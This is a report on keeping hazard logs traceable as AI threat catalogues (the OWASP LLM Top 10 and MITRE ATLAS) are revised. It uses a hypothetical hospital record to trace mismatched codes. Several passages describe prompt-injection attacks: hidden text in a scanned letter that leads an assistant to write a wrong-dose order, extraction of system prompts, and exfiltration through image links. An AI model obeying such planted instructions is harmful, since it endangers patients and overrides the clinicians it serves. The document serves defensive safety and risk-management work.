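# Keeping hazard logs traceable when AI threat catalogues are revised

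## Hazard logs and the threat catalogues they cite

A hazard log is a safety team's register of one system's hazards, with their causes, risk ratings, controls, evidence and status. Defence contractors and suppliers of health software have long kept such logs, usually because a standard or a customer requires it. Teams that build on large language models (LLMs) keep them too, and they often use public lists of attacks, such as the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications and MITRE ATLAS, to describe how an attacker might cause a hazard. They usually record the borrowed entry as a short code, such as "LLM07" or "AML.T0053". The publishers revise these lists, so a code may refer to a different weakness two years after an engineer entered it, even though the log itself has not changed.

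### What a hazard log holds

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), also known as Defence Standard 00-056, defines a hazard log as a "continually updated" record of a system's hazards, the accidents they could cause and the steps leading from hazard to accident. According to the Ministry's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022), a procedure for project teams, some people find the name misleading because the log also covers controls, risk evaluations and the reasons for accepting any remaining risk.

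A hazard record is the log's entry for one hazard. The procedure suggests that it include a unique reference, a short description of the hazard, the severity of the accident it could cause, target and predicted probabilities, the action that reduces the risk (or the justification for taking none), and a cross-reference to the full analysis. Each control has an owner. One control can serve several hazards, and one hazard can lead to several accidents, so the links between hazards, accidents and controls may be many-to-many.

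Definitions of "hazard" vary. Thomas (2013), in the hazard analysis slides *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, defines it as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to an accident when the environment is at its worst. The defence standard's definition is wider and includes any item, event, activity or situation that could cause harm. For a system that people may attack, it works better to define a hazard much as Thomas does, as a system state that can lead to harm under foreseeable conditions. Under the wider definition, a team can log an attack itself as a hazard, because an attack is an event that could cause harm. The record then has the same subject as an entry in a threat catalogue, and its meaning shifts whenever the publisher edits that entry.

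The Ministry of Defence tells teams never to delete a hazard from the log, only to close it and mark it as out of scope or not credible, with the justification. The log stays with the system for its whole life and is then kept as a historical record, which may be used in legal proceedings. OWASP has published three editions of its LLM list since 2023, so a log kept for a decade will cite many editions that have since been replaced.

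The log also provides material for the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In the ministry's procedure, the log is the primary source for that argument. Suppose a safety case includes the claim that a hospital system will not expose patients to an unacceptable risk of wrong doses. An assessor who doubts the claim checks the hazard records on dosing, reads which controls each one relies on, and follows the references to test results. If a cause is missing from a record, or doesn't mean what the team intended, the argument that relies on that record may be weaker than it looks.

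Health services in England work in much the same way. The standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that deploy it. The NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains that DCB0129 requires a hazard log and a clinical safety case report, which a clinical safety officer reviews. The current versions of the standards date from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* reports that all 11 of its 2025 focus groups named gaps in scope, including AI governance. Some proposals already try to fill this gap. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025), for example, would put analyses of a model's transparency and bias into the hazard log, where they would also serve as early evidence for the safety case.

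NHS England's *Clinical Safety* adds that a supplier's log must make updates easy to track, through version control or timestamps. This requirement covers only the log's own history, so a supplier can meet it in full and still cite outside documents that have no version on them.

### What a threat catalogue holds

A threat catalogue is a published, numbered list of attacks or weaknesses. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), a study of what insurers cover, counts the OWASP list and ATLAS among a small set of "authoritative threat catalogs" that the security literature has converged on.

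OWASP is an open community of security practitioners, and its LLM list has ten ranked entries. The newest edition, which OWASP (2026) dates to 3 August, gives explanations, attack scenarios and mitigations for the entries. ATLAS comes from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, and is much longer. Version 5.1.0, from November 2025, had 16 tactics (an attacker's aims) and 84 techniques (ways of achieving them). ATLAS is also machine-readable. The data file in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) gives every technique an identifier, name, description, creation date and last-modified date.

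These lists give security teams a shared vocabulary. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, found that without one, teams often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. A code such as AML.T0051.001 lets a hospital's engineers, a supplier and an outside assessor discuss the same attack without first agreeing on a name for it.

An attack described in a threat catalogue belongs in a hazard log as a cause, not as a hazard. Under AML.T0051.001, titled "Indirect", MITRE describes an adversary who injects prompts, perhaps hidden from the user, through a separate channel that the model reads, such as text or images from a database or website. The description includes no patient, drug or particular piece of software, so it fits a travel-booking assistant as well as a medical one. The defence standard makes the same distinction. Under it, contractors should consider unauthorised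 electronic interactions where they might be "a contributory cause of a hazard or accident".

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, say that the threats modelling methods produce are "usually abstract and vague", too vague for anyone to rate their likelihood or impact. To address this, they first model one healthcare system, made up of a web application, a platform that stores patient records, an orchestrator, outside resources and the LLM. They then collect threats from ATLAS, OWASP and conventional security and arrange them in attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into the steps that achieve it. Each threat has a precondition, an execution phase and a final impact. For indirect prompt injection, the precondition is that the system takes in outside content without cleaning it. In the execution phase, an attacker plants a hidden instruction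 in a source the system trusts. The impact is an unauthorised intervention in treatment, such as recommending a drug the patient must not take.

Only that last step comes close to what a hazard record describes, and MITRE could not have written it, because it depends on what this system does and for whom. The trees also show that catalogue entries and hazards have a many-to-many relation. Nagaraja and Bahsi point out that indirect prompt injection shares its precondition with knowledge-base poisoning, so one weakness in the system can connect two catalogue entries to the same hazard.

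### Record H-07

A hypothetical hospital runs an LLM assistant that reads incoming letters, drafts medication orders and can write them to the ordering system. In 2024 the safety team added record H-07 to its hazard log.

| Field | Content of H-07 |
|---|---|
| Hazard | An order that the assistant wrote stands in the ordering system with a wrong dose |
| Cause | The assistant follows an instruction in text hidden in a scanned referral letter |
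| Possible harm | The patient receives an overdose, or too little of a necessary drug |
| Risk rating | Severity 4 of 5, likelihood 2 of 5 |
| Controls | A pharmacist checks each order before release; the assistant can call only the tools on a fixed list |
| Evidence | Results of a 2024 test with doctored letters |
| Catalogue citations | LLM07; AML.T0051.001; AML.T0053 |
| Status | The clinical safety officer accepted the remaining risk in 2024 |

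The team used "LLM07" to mean Insecure Plugin Design, the seventh entry in the 2023 edition of the OWASP list. At the time, "plugin" was the usual name for a connection that lets a model use other software, such as the assistant's link to the ordering system. AML.T0051.001 covers the hidden text, and AML.T0053 covers the next step, in which the attacker uses the assistant's access to place the order.

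### Three jobs of a citation

The citations field lists three codes but not the reasons for citing them. A citation in a hazard record can serve any of three purposes, and a revision of the catalogue affects each one differently.

A citation in a hazard log may show where an idea came from. For example, a team might go through the OWASP list in a workshop, reach the entry on plugins, and ask what would happen if the link to the ordering system accepted bad input. "LLM07" in the log then records which entry prompted the question. That record stays true when the list is revised, but someone who looks the code up in the wrong edition will misunderstand the team's thinking. Fixing this is a clerical task of finding out which edition the team used and recording it.

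A citation that names a cause is more exposed to catalogue revisions because it stands in for a description. The engineer who entered AML.T0053 relied on MITRE's text to describe the ways an agent's tools can be misused. MITRE has since renamed the entry, and last modified it on 31 July 2026. The current text includes deep links and similar operating-system mechanisms, which an agent can use to trigger actions in an installed application that it was not given as a tool, possibly without the usual user confirmation. The fixed tool list in H-07 may offer no protection against this. A wrong dose in the ordering system is as dangerous as it was in 2024, but the list of possible causes may have grown. The rating may also be out of date. Nagaraja and Bahsi score the likelihood of a risk by its most feasible attack path, so one new, easier path is enough to raise the score.

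Finally, a citation may support a claim that the team covered the whole catalogue. On the front page of the hospital's log, the team might state that it considered every entry in the OWASP list, using the codes in the records as proof for each entry. Because this claim is about the whole list, it no longer holds for the current edition if OWASP adds an entry on a new subject, even though the existing records are unaffected. Checking the records whose citations have changed will not reveal the problem, because the new entry has no record.

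Renumbering a threat catalogue can break a hazard log's citations without creating gaps in its coverage. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, Excessive Agency (giving a model more power to act than it needs) moved from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition. A log that identifies this cause only as "LLM06" now points to the wrong entry, but a team that worked through Excessive Agency under its old number has still covered it.

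Coverage claims need some caution even when they are current. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the OWASP list as intentionally limited to the ten most prominent risks, with little on the stages of a system's life. The defence standard calls for all hazards "from all credible causes" to be identified. Working through all ten entries can help a team find hazards, but it is poor evidence that the team has found them all. The team also has no grounds for closing a hazard when OWASP drops an entry, because a weakness that is no longer among the ten most prominent may still be present in the hospital.

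In H-07, "LLM07" plausibly serves all three purposes. It records where the idea came from, identifies a weakness in the link to the ordering system, and marks one of the catalogue's ten entries as covered. Whoever maintains the log in late 2026 has to work out which purposes the citation serves before deciding how a new edition affects the record.

### Tracing in both directions

Traceability is the ability to follow such links to the right place. Safety engineers mostly use the word for links inside a project. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), on medical devices, lists what a safety document must link to: requirements, design elements, risk controls, verification evidence and decisions about residual risk. A catalogue citation links to a text outside the project, which somebody else controls and can change without telling the hospital.

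Traceability from record to entry means that a reader of H-07 can find the text the team relied on. An assessor needs this to judge whether the controls address the cause. It requires an identifier, a release, and a copy of that release that the reader can still open. The two ATLAS codes only partly meet these requirements. They lead to entries that MITRE created in October 2023, and the modification dates indicate that the wording has changed since 2024, but not how.

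Traceability from entry to record means that someone who learns of a change to AML.T0053 can list every record that depends on it. The maintainer needs this when a new release comes out. It works only if the codes are in a searchable field and the search accounts for the links between parent entries and sub-entries. For example, a change to the parent entry AML.T0051 may matter to H-07, which cites only the sub-entry AML.T0051.001. The search will miss any record that describes the attack in free text without a code.

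A log can be traceable in one direction but not in the other. Searching the hospital's log for "LLM07" finds H-07. It would also find a 2025 record that used the same code for the seventh entry in that year's edition, and the two results would look alike.

Revisions to safety standards have caused the same problem before. When the Ministry of Defence reissued Defence Standard 00-056 in 2023, the clause numbers moved by two. In the standard's own example, clause 8.1 "now reads 6.1", so anyone who follows an old reference to 8.1 finds a clause on audits. Under the same standard, a reference without an edition means the edition current at the date of the tender or contract, unless the text indicates another. If the hospital had adopted a similar rule, using the date of the record instead, H-07 would be readable today.

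A document's date doesn't reliably show which edition of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications it follows. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), from October, still classifies threats by the 2023 edition, with insecure plugins at LLM07. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) appeared in September, a month after the newest edition, but follows the 2025 one. Both name the year of the edition they use. *ThreMoLIA* (2025), on threat modelling for LLM applications, gives only a web address for the list. It calls Model Theft the last threat, which was true of the 2023 edition, but the 2025 edition ends with Unbounded Consumption. Adding the year to the identifier removes the ambiguity, as *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (2025) does by writing "LLM10:2025".

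H-07 has no such suffix. Since the team wrote it, OWASP has published two more editions, each with a different risk in seventh place, so "LLM07" alone no longer identifies a single risk.

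## What changed in the OWASP list between 2023, 2025 and 2026

The number in an OWASP code is a rank, from LLM01 for the risk that the project's contributors put first to LLM10 for the one they put tenth. OWASP reassigns the numbers with each edition, so "LLM07", the hospital team's code for Insecure Plugin Design, meant System Prompt Leakage in the 2025 edition and has meant Misinformation since August 2026.

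OWASP (2023) published version 1.1 of the first edition on 16 October 2023. OWASP (2024) announced the second edition on 19 November 2024 but called it the "2025" list, so a record from December 2024 may well be based on it. OWASP's download page dates the third edition to 3 August 2026, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* dates it to 4 August.

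| Number | 2023 (v1.1) | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection |
| LLM02 | Insecure Output Handling | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| LLM03 | Training Data Poisoning | Supply Chain | Excessive Agency |
| LLM04 | Model Denial of Service | Data and Model Poisoning | Supply Chain |
| LLM05 | Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Improper Output Handling | Data and Model Poisoning |
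| LLM06 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Excessive Agency | Unbounded Consumption |
| LLM07 | Insecure Plugin Design | System Prompt Leakage | Misinformation |
| LLM08 | Excessive Agency | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Hidden Context Exposure |
| LLM09 | Overreliance | Misinformation | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |
| LLM10 | Model Theft | Unbounded Consumption | Improper Output Handling |

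The 2025 column comes from the list of entries on OWASP's web page *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*. The 2026 column follows an Invicti article that quotes the released document. SC Media, a security news outlet, gives the same order, and the project's September announcement, OWASP (2026), also ranks Excessive Agency third.

### Which numbers kept their subject

Prompt Injection (LLM01) is the only subject with the same number in all three editions. Between 2023 and 2025, LLM09 went from Overreliance to Misinformation. If that is one subject under a new title, LLM01 and LLM09 both kept their subjects. Otherwise only LLM01 did. Between 2025 and 2026, LLM01 and LLM02 kept their subjects, and the subjects of the other eight numbers changed.

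LLM10 was Model Theft in the 2023 edition and became Unbounded Consumption in 2025. The new entry is about runaway use of a model but also covers cloning one, so someone who looked up an old "LLM10" reference in the 2025 edition would, by luck, have found partly relevant text. In the 2026 edition, LLM10 is Improper Output Handling, which has no connection with stolen models.

A wrong lookup is easiest to catch when the result clearly doesn't fit the hazard. Suppose an assessor reads "LLM07" in the hospital's record H-07 and opens the 2025 edition, where LLM07 is System Prompt Leakage. That has little to do with a wrong dose in the ordering system, so the assessor will probably suspect a mistake. The mistake is harder to catch in the 2026 edition, where LLM07 is Misinformation. This entry covers confident but false output that leads to a wrong action, which could describe a wrong dose. The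 assessor could accept the citation and look for controls against invented facts, when the team's concern in 2024 was the link to the ordering system.

The team copied its code exactly as OWASP had printed it. The headings in the 2023 document give no year ("LLM07: Insecure Plugin Design"), whereas OWASP's pages for the next edition include the year in the code. Even with the year added, a 2023 code is slightly ambiguous, because OWASP changed the numbering while drafting the list. OWASP (2023) listed Insecure Plugins as LLM10 in draft 0.5, but the subject had moved to LLM07 by version 1.1.

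### Where the 2023 entries went

Six of the ten 2023 entries have an obvious counterpart in 2025. Prompt Injection, Sensitive Information Disclosure and Excessive Agency kept their titles. Supply Chain Vulnerabilities became Supply Chain, Training Data Poisoning became Data and Model Poisoning, and Insecure Output Handling became Improper Output Handling.

That last change seems to affect only the title, since OWASP opens the definition with the same words in both editions, describing insufficient validation, sanitisation and handling of a model's output before it goes downstream. OWASP didn't update the title throughout its site, and *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* still contrasts its subject with the old title, "Insecure Output Handling". A maintainer who searches by title instead of by number will therefore miss some matches.

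The other four entries are harder to trace. According to the 2024 announcement, OWASP widened one of them, Model Denial of Service, into Unbounded Consumption to include resource management and unexpected costs. The 2025 text gives the example of "denial of wallet", in which an attacker sends so many requests to a pay-per-use service that the bill causes financial harm. A record that cites the 2023 entry for an outage still fits under Unbounded Consumption, although the new entry is much broader.

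OWASP's announcement does not mention the remaining three (Insecure Plugin Design, Model Theft and Overreliance), so anyone who cites them has to work out from the texts where their content went.

OWASP's 2023 entry on **Insecure Plugin Design** described plugins with insecure inputs and too little access control, which attackers could exploit to run code remotely. Pillar Security, an AI security company, says that Excessive Agency now covers aspects of this risk. The wording of the 2025 Excessive Agency entry supports that reading. It refers to "extensions", which vendors also call tools, skills or plugins, and one of its examples is a plugin that fails to filter out commands the application doesn't need. The older version, LLM08, defined agency as an ability to interface with other systems and named a malicious plugin as one of several possible triggers.

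The fit is incomplete, though, because Insecure Plugin Design was about how well the plugin was built, while Excessive Agency is about how much power the developer gave the model. The hospital could give its assistant very little power by restricting it to a single tool that creates orders for the current patient, and that tool might still accept 50 milligrams when the decimal point in 5.0 was missing. The 2025 entry recommends input sanitisation and checks on requests to downstream systems, but only as items in a list of mitigations. Two controls in H-07, the fixed list of tools and the pharmacist's check, correspond closely to other items in that list.

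The 2023 Model Theft entry covered unauthorised access to a proprietary model, copying it, and exfiltrating it. In 2025 OWASP put three related attacks under Unbounded Consumption: querying a model until its answers suffice to rebuild part of it, using its output to train a functional equivalent, and harvesting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) through side channels. All three involve using the running model. An employee who copies the weights file from a server causes no excessive use, so the theft falls outside the entry's definition, even though the recommended mitigations include access controls on model repositories. A hazard log record of such a theft would have no exact 2025 entry to cite.

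OWASP's 2023 summary of Overreliance was about people or systems that depend on a model without oversight, with misinformation as one consequence. The corresponding 2025 entry starts from the false output. Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* treats the 2025 entry as an update of the old guidance, while Pillar Security says more cautiously that it addresses Overreliance in part. That caution is justified for a hazard log, because "the pharmacist approves drafts without reading them" and "the assistant invents a dose" are different causes of the same hazard, and a control that works on one may do nothing for the other. A log entry that cites Overreliance most likely refers to the first cause.

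System Prompt Leakage and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses replaced Insecure Plugin Design and Model Theft on the list. OWASP added System Prompt Leakage after real exploits and requests from its community. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions an application gives its model. OWASP added Vector and Embedding Weaknesses in response to requests for guidance on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an application looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. The application often finds these documents using embeddings, which are numerical representations of text.

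The 2023 list already touched on both subjects. One scenario under Prompt Injection (LLM01) has an attacker asking a model to repeat its system prompt, and the entry on poisoning covers tampering with data in the embedding process. A 2024 record that cites LLM01 for a leaked system prompt was correct at the time, but the 2025 edition has a closer entry.

### What the 2026 edition covers

From 2025 to 2026, OWASP kept the same subjects on its list, reordered them and retitled one. The contents of the entries changed more than their order and titles did.

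*LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* became Hidden Context Exposure in 2026. The 2025 entry dealt with the risk that the instructions steering a model also contain secrets, such as credentials. According to Invicti, the 2026 entry covers everything in the model's input that the user doesn't see, including developer instructions, retrieved policy text, and the schemas for the tools it can call. SecureFlag, a security training company, says exposure matters for security when it reveals secrets, policy logic, tool definitions or other details that materially help an attacker.

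Under the 2025 text, an engineer at the hospital could reasonably have written "not applicable, our system prompt holds no credentials". But the assistant's hidden context also includes the description of the ordering tool and perhaps the rules on which doses need a second signature. Someone who extracts these details would know how to word a doctored referral letter. Invicti reports that OWASP likewise treats exposure as an amplifier of other attacks and rates its severity from informational to critical.

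Improper Output Handling fell from fifth place to tenth, the largest drop of any entry, but its scope grew. It now explicitly covers terminals and coding tools that obey ANSI escape sequences, which are character codes that let a model's output manipulate the reader's screen. It also covers software that displays a model's output and automatically fetches any image or link in it. An attacker can put stolen data into an image's address, and the reader's program sends that data to the attacker when it fetches the image. OWASP described this attack in 2023 as a scenario under Prompt Injection, so it can appear under LLM01 in an older log and under LLM10 in a newer one.

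A fall in rank does not mean that an entry's scope has shrunk. Five entries fell between 2025 and 2026, and according to Invicti, only Vector and Embedding Weaknesses kept the same scope. Data and Model Poisoning fell one place but now also covers the subversion of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a trained model to a narrower task. Advait Patel, a security engineer who spoke to the software security company ReversingLabs, called the drop in output handling's rank "a relative move on a crowded list".

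Among the entries that held or gained rank, Prompt Injection now includes instructions in images, audio or video, and instructions that persist in a model's memory after the session ends. The first addition is closely relevant to H-07, whose cause is hidden text in a scanned letter. Unbounded Consumption now centres on cost asymmetry, where an attacker spends almost nothing to trigger very expensive computation, though Infosecurity Magazine notes that it still covers model cloning. Misinformation used to be mostly about users who trust fluent text too readily. The new text extends it to output that feeds an automated workflow or another agent with no person in between.

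OWASP also limited the LLM list to models that serve as a component of an application. It has a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025, for models that act, using tools and keeping memory between sessions. OWASP says that neither list is complete alone. The hospital's assistant is a component when it drafts an order, but it also acts when it writes the order to the system. Covering the whole LLM list would therefore still leave out part of what OWASP considers relevant.

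### How OWASP ranked the 2026 entries

OWASP decided its earlier rankings by vote. For the first edition, a team of nearly 500 experts wrote up 43 threats and cut them to ten over several rounds of voting. The 2025 edition was also based on brainstorming, votes and feedback from practitioners. In 2026 OWASP still held a vote, but for the first time it had enough data on actual incidents to test the result.

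According to ReversingLabs, which quotes the project's founder Steve Wilson, the project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. It then built classifiers, which identified 6,639 of the records, about 86%, as detailed enough to sort. The vote counts for three quarters of the final ranking and the incident data for one quarter. OWASP reasons that the list is a consensus product and that one noisy year of data should not override the judgment of hundreds of practitioners. The incident data can still move an entry by a tier where it differs widely from the vote.

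The practitioner vote and the incident record differed most on Misinformation. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top by incidents, and it ended up seventh, two places higher than before. Prompt Injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would look much the same if victims often failed to recognise or report injections. Invicti says the low count means the defences are working, which the data don't establish.

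An outsider can't recompute the list from the published weights. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of each entry's vote and incident ranks, Sensitive Information Disclosure, where Invicti says the vote and the incidents fully agree, would have scored about 2. Prompt Injection would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5 and lost first place. It kept first place, so OWASP must have combined something other than ranks, perhaps scores on which Prompt Injection led the vote by a wide margin.

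OWASP's ranks don't measure the risk in a particular system. The likelihood of 2 out of 5 in H-07 is an estimate for one assistant in one hospital, backed up by a pharmacist, whereas OWASP's rank combines the concerns of practitioners everywhere with a count of public incidents. Security specialists also disagree about the ranks. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that he was sceptical of third place for Excessive Agency, because an AI system needs a good deal of agency to find and repair its own faults. Copying the rank into the risk rating would be a mistake, whether or not a change of rank alone should prompt a review.

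### Conflicting versions of the 2026 list

A maintainer who searches the web for the new numbers can easily find wrong ones. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* reports the incident figures and the weighting correctly, but its table lists the wrong subject for every number from LLM04 to LLM10. The article's text contradicts the table on two entries. It puts Improper Output Handling tenth and Unbounded Consumption four places higher than before, while the table puts them sixth and tenth. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reproduced the faulty table in translation, so finding the same numbers on both sites doesn't confirm them.

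Another page, *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026): What Changed and What It Means for Your Security Program*, was online by 14 March 2026, more than four months before OWASP released the 2026 edition that the page claims to describe. It compares "2025" and "2026" entries and details what OWASP had supposedly changed in each. Its 2025 column is actually the 2023 list. Its 2026 column has Excessive Agency at LLM07 and Misinformation at LLM10, and only LLM01 and LLM09 match the edition that OWASP later published. The page also says that Insecure Plugin Design had just become part of Excessive Agency, but to the extent that this happened, it happened in the 2025 edition.

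Some pages are merely mislabelled. *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026) mapped to tools*, available in June 2026, uses the 2025 numbers, with Excessive Agency at LLM06. Its title seems to put the current year on what was then the current list. An engineer who copies the code and year from such a page into a hazard log will write "LLM06:2026", which is correctly formatted but cites the wrong entry.

Even articles that list the entries in the right order contain errors. Invicti calls Excessive Agency's rise of three places the biggest, although its list shows Unbounded Consumption rising four. The new material on terminal escape sequences and automatic link fetching belongs to Improper Output Handling, but ReversingLabs attributes it to the entry on embeddings, so a maintainer who relied on that article would reopen the wrong records.

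Old numbers also stay in use because the pages that list them are still online. Excessive Agency, for example, has a 2023 OWASP page that numbers it LLM08 and a 2025 page that numbers it LLM06. Respan, an AI software company, says the older project page on owasp.org is now an archive of the 2023 list and refers readers elsewhere for current information. According to the security firm DeepStrike, OWASP's main page for the list still showed the 2025 entries in November 2026, three months after the new edition came out. CrowdStrike, a large security vendor, was still explaining the 2023 numbers in September 2026 and suggesting that readers map them to their risk registers.

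The safest source for the 2026 list is the document on OWASP's download page. Readers can quickly check any other page that claims to give the list by looking at LLM10, which should be Improper Output Handling. LLM10 is Model Theft in the 2023 list, Misinformation in the premature guide, and Unbounded Consumption in both the 2025 list and the Cyber Security News table.

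## How MITRE ATLAS adds, renames and removes techniques

MITRE can add dozens of techniques to ATLAS without renumbering the existing ones, because an ATLAS number only identifies an entry, while an OWASP number gives its rank. The two ATLAS codes in the hospital's record H-07, AML.T0051.001 and AML.T0053, therefore still lead to the entries the team chose in 2024, while the subject of "LLM07" has changed twice. But MITRE does rewrite entries, and in July 2026 three techniques and their numbers disappeared from its data file.

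### The identifier scheme

Every ATLAS identifier begins with "AML", short for adversarial machine learning. Tactics then have "TA" and four digits, as in AML.TA0005 (Execution), and techniques have "T" and four digits. A sub-technique is a more specific form of a technique, and its identifier adds a point and three digits to the technique's. For example, AML.T0051 is LLM Prompt Injection, and its sub-techniques AML.T0051.000, AML.T0051.001 and AML.T0051.002 are Direct, Indirect and Triggered.

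The number in a technique's ID doesn't show which tactic it serves, and one technique may serve several. For example, MITRE describes jailbreaking an LLM (AML.T0054) as a means of defence evasion, privilege escalation or command and control. The number doesn't reliably show a technique's age either, since AML.T0072 dates from April 2024 and the lower-numbered AML.T0071 from March 2025.

The closest ATLAS comes to ranking its techniques is a "maturity" field, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced in September 2025. A technique is "Feasible" if it has worked in a research setting, "Demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "Realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. Both ATLAS codes in H-07 are marked "Demonstrated". Their parent, AML.T0051, is marked "Realized", so a maintainer who looks up the parent by mistake will think that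 attackers have used this form of the attack in a real incident.

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems, and the codes are so similar that a small slip can produce a valid code with the wrong meaning. AML.TA0007 is Defense Evasion in ATLAS, but without the AML prefix it becomes TA0007, which is Discovery in ATT&CK. Collection and Exfiltration have the same digits in both catalogues (0009 and 0010), so a spot check on those two tactics wouldn't reveal a missing prefix. ATLAS also numbers sub-techniques from 000, while ATT&CK starts at 001, so Application Access Token is AML.T0091.000 in ATLAS and T1550.001 in ATT&CK. An engineer used to ATT&CK could easily mistake AML.T0051.000 for the general entry on prompt injection, when it covers only the direct form.

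Titles are a poor substitute for codes because they aren't unique. In the July 2026 file, the sub-techniques AML.T0002.000 (public data that an attacker collects) and AML.T0115.000 (poisoned data that an attacker publishes) are both titled "Datasets". A citation that gives only that title could refer to either.

### Growth since 2021

The ATLAS data had 30 techniques and 17 sub-techniques when MITRE (2021) launched the website in June 2021, and the July 2026 file has 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques. Published totals for the releases in between are less reliable than they appear.

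| Release | Date | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0 | June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 |
| 5.0.0 | September 2025 | 15 | 66 (probably too low) | 46 (probably too low) |
| 5.1.0 | November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 |
| 2026.05 | May 2026 | 16 | 101 | not known |
| 2026.07 | July 2026 | 16 | 101 | 77 |

The figures for version 5.0.0 come from MITRE's release note, but they conflict with its later data. In the July 2026 file, 73 techniques have creation dates of 30 September 2025 or earlier, seven more than the note's total. The 73 exclude any technique that MITRE has since removed.

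Two commercial pages give the same count of 84 techniques for different releases. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* lists 16 tactics and 84 techniques for version 5.1.0, from November 2025. LatticeFlow's *MITRE / ATLAS* lists the same totals for version 5.4.0, from February 2026, along with 56 sub-techniques.

The creation dates in MITRE's file support Vectra AI's account. Of the techniques that still existed in July 2026, 82 date from 5 November 2025 or earlier. Adding AML.T0019 and AML.T0058, two of the three techniques that had disappeared by July, brings the total to 84. Sub-techniques from the same period total 56. By the end of January 2026, 94 of the surviving techniques existed, so 84 can't be the total for February. LatticeFlow seems to have put a newer version number on the November figures.

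Mistakes like this spread through copying between pages. AI Era's reference page *MITRE ATLAS* warns that its version numbers and technique counts come mainly from Vectra AI, not from MITRE's changelog. A safety team that needs a total, perhaps to support a claim that it considered every technique, should count the techniques in the data file for the release it used.

Comparing totals can miss changes, even when the totals are correct. ATLAS had 16 tactics in 2021 and has 16 now, but the set has changed. MITRE imported 14 of the original tactics from ATT&CK, and the other two were its own. Two tactics in the current file date from 2021 (AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging). Ten more date from January 2022, when MITRE apparently gave the imported tactics ATLAS numbers and dropped some of them. It added the last four between October 2023 and October 2025.

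### Monthly releases and calendar versions

MITRE now publishes ATLAS much more often than OWASP publishes its list. In May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) reported in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that ATLAS had moved to monthly releases. They credit Secure AI, a project that MITRE runs with companies such as Microsoft and the hospital operator HCA Healthcare. The phase of the project that ended with the April 2026 updates produced more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, along with at least ten mitigations and 20 case studies.

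The monthly batches vary in size. In the July file, three sub-techniques date from 22 April, two techniques and one sub-technique from 30 June, and one technique and seven sub-techniques from 31 July. No entries date from May, although MITRE gave most existing techniques a new modification date that month.

MITRE also changed how it numbers ATLAS releases. Up to early 2026 it used three-part numbers, such as 5.0.0 and 5.4.0. By May it had switched to the year and month, as in 2026.05 and 2026.07. The new numbers show roughly when a release came out, so a maintainer can easily match it to the date of a hazard record, but they don't show how much changed. ATT&CK's numbers show more about the size of a change. According to MITRE's *Version History*, the major number goes up with each main release, and the minor number goes up with small releases, which correct typos and data but don't usually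 add content.

The July file has a second version number, "format-version: 6.0.0", which describes how the file arranges its data. Because it looks like the next release after 5.4.0, someone could easily write "ATLAS v6.0.0" in a hazard log and cite a release that doesn't exist. The format number may also stay the same for many releases, so it can't identify one. Someone could make a similar mistake with earlier version numbers. In September 2025, for example, MITRE released version 5.0.0 of the data together with version 4.6.0 of the website.

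The new format affects any script that reads ATLAS. MITRE's *ATLAS Data*, the guide to the older format, describes a single file, ATLAS.yaml. Its top level had an identifier, a name, a version number and a list of matrices, and each matrix contained its own tactics, techniques and mitigations. The guide's sample code opens the first matrix and reads the techniques from there. Format 6.0.0 has no list of matrices. It puts the techniques at the top level under their identifiers and the release number in a section called "collection". The old sample code would therefore stop with an error, which is inconvenient but much safer than reading the wrong data without warning.

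MITRE's file names have also become more useful for identifying releases. The older guide describes one file name for every release, so people have to open a saved copy of ATLAS.yaml to find its version. The copy of the May release in AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), a third-party archive page, came from a file called ATLAS-2026.05.yaml.

The collection's modification date, at the top of the file, is 27 May 2026 in both the May and July releases, even though the July file contains entries that MITRE created or changed on 31 July. A script that checks only this date would have missed the July release. The version number in the same section did change, so it is the better field to watch.

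### New titles under old numbers

H-07 cited AML.T0053 in 2024, when the technique was titled LLM Plugin Compromise. In version 5.0.0, MITRE changed the title to AI Agent Tool Invocation but kept the number. The release note lists the technique as updated, with the old title in brackets.

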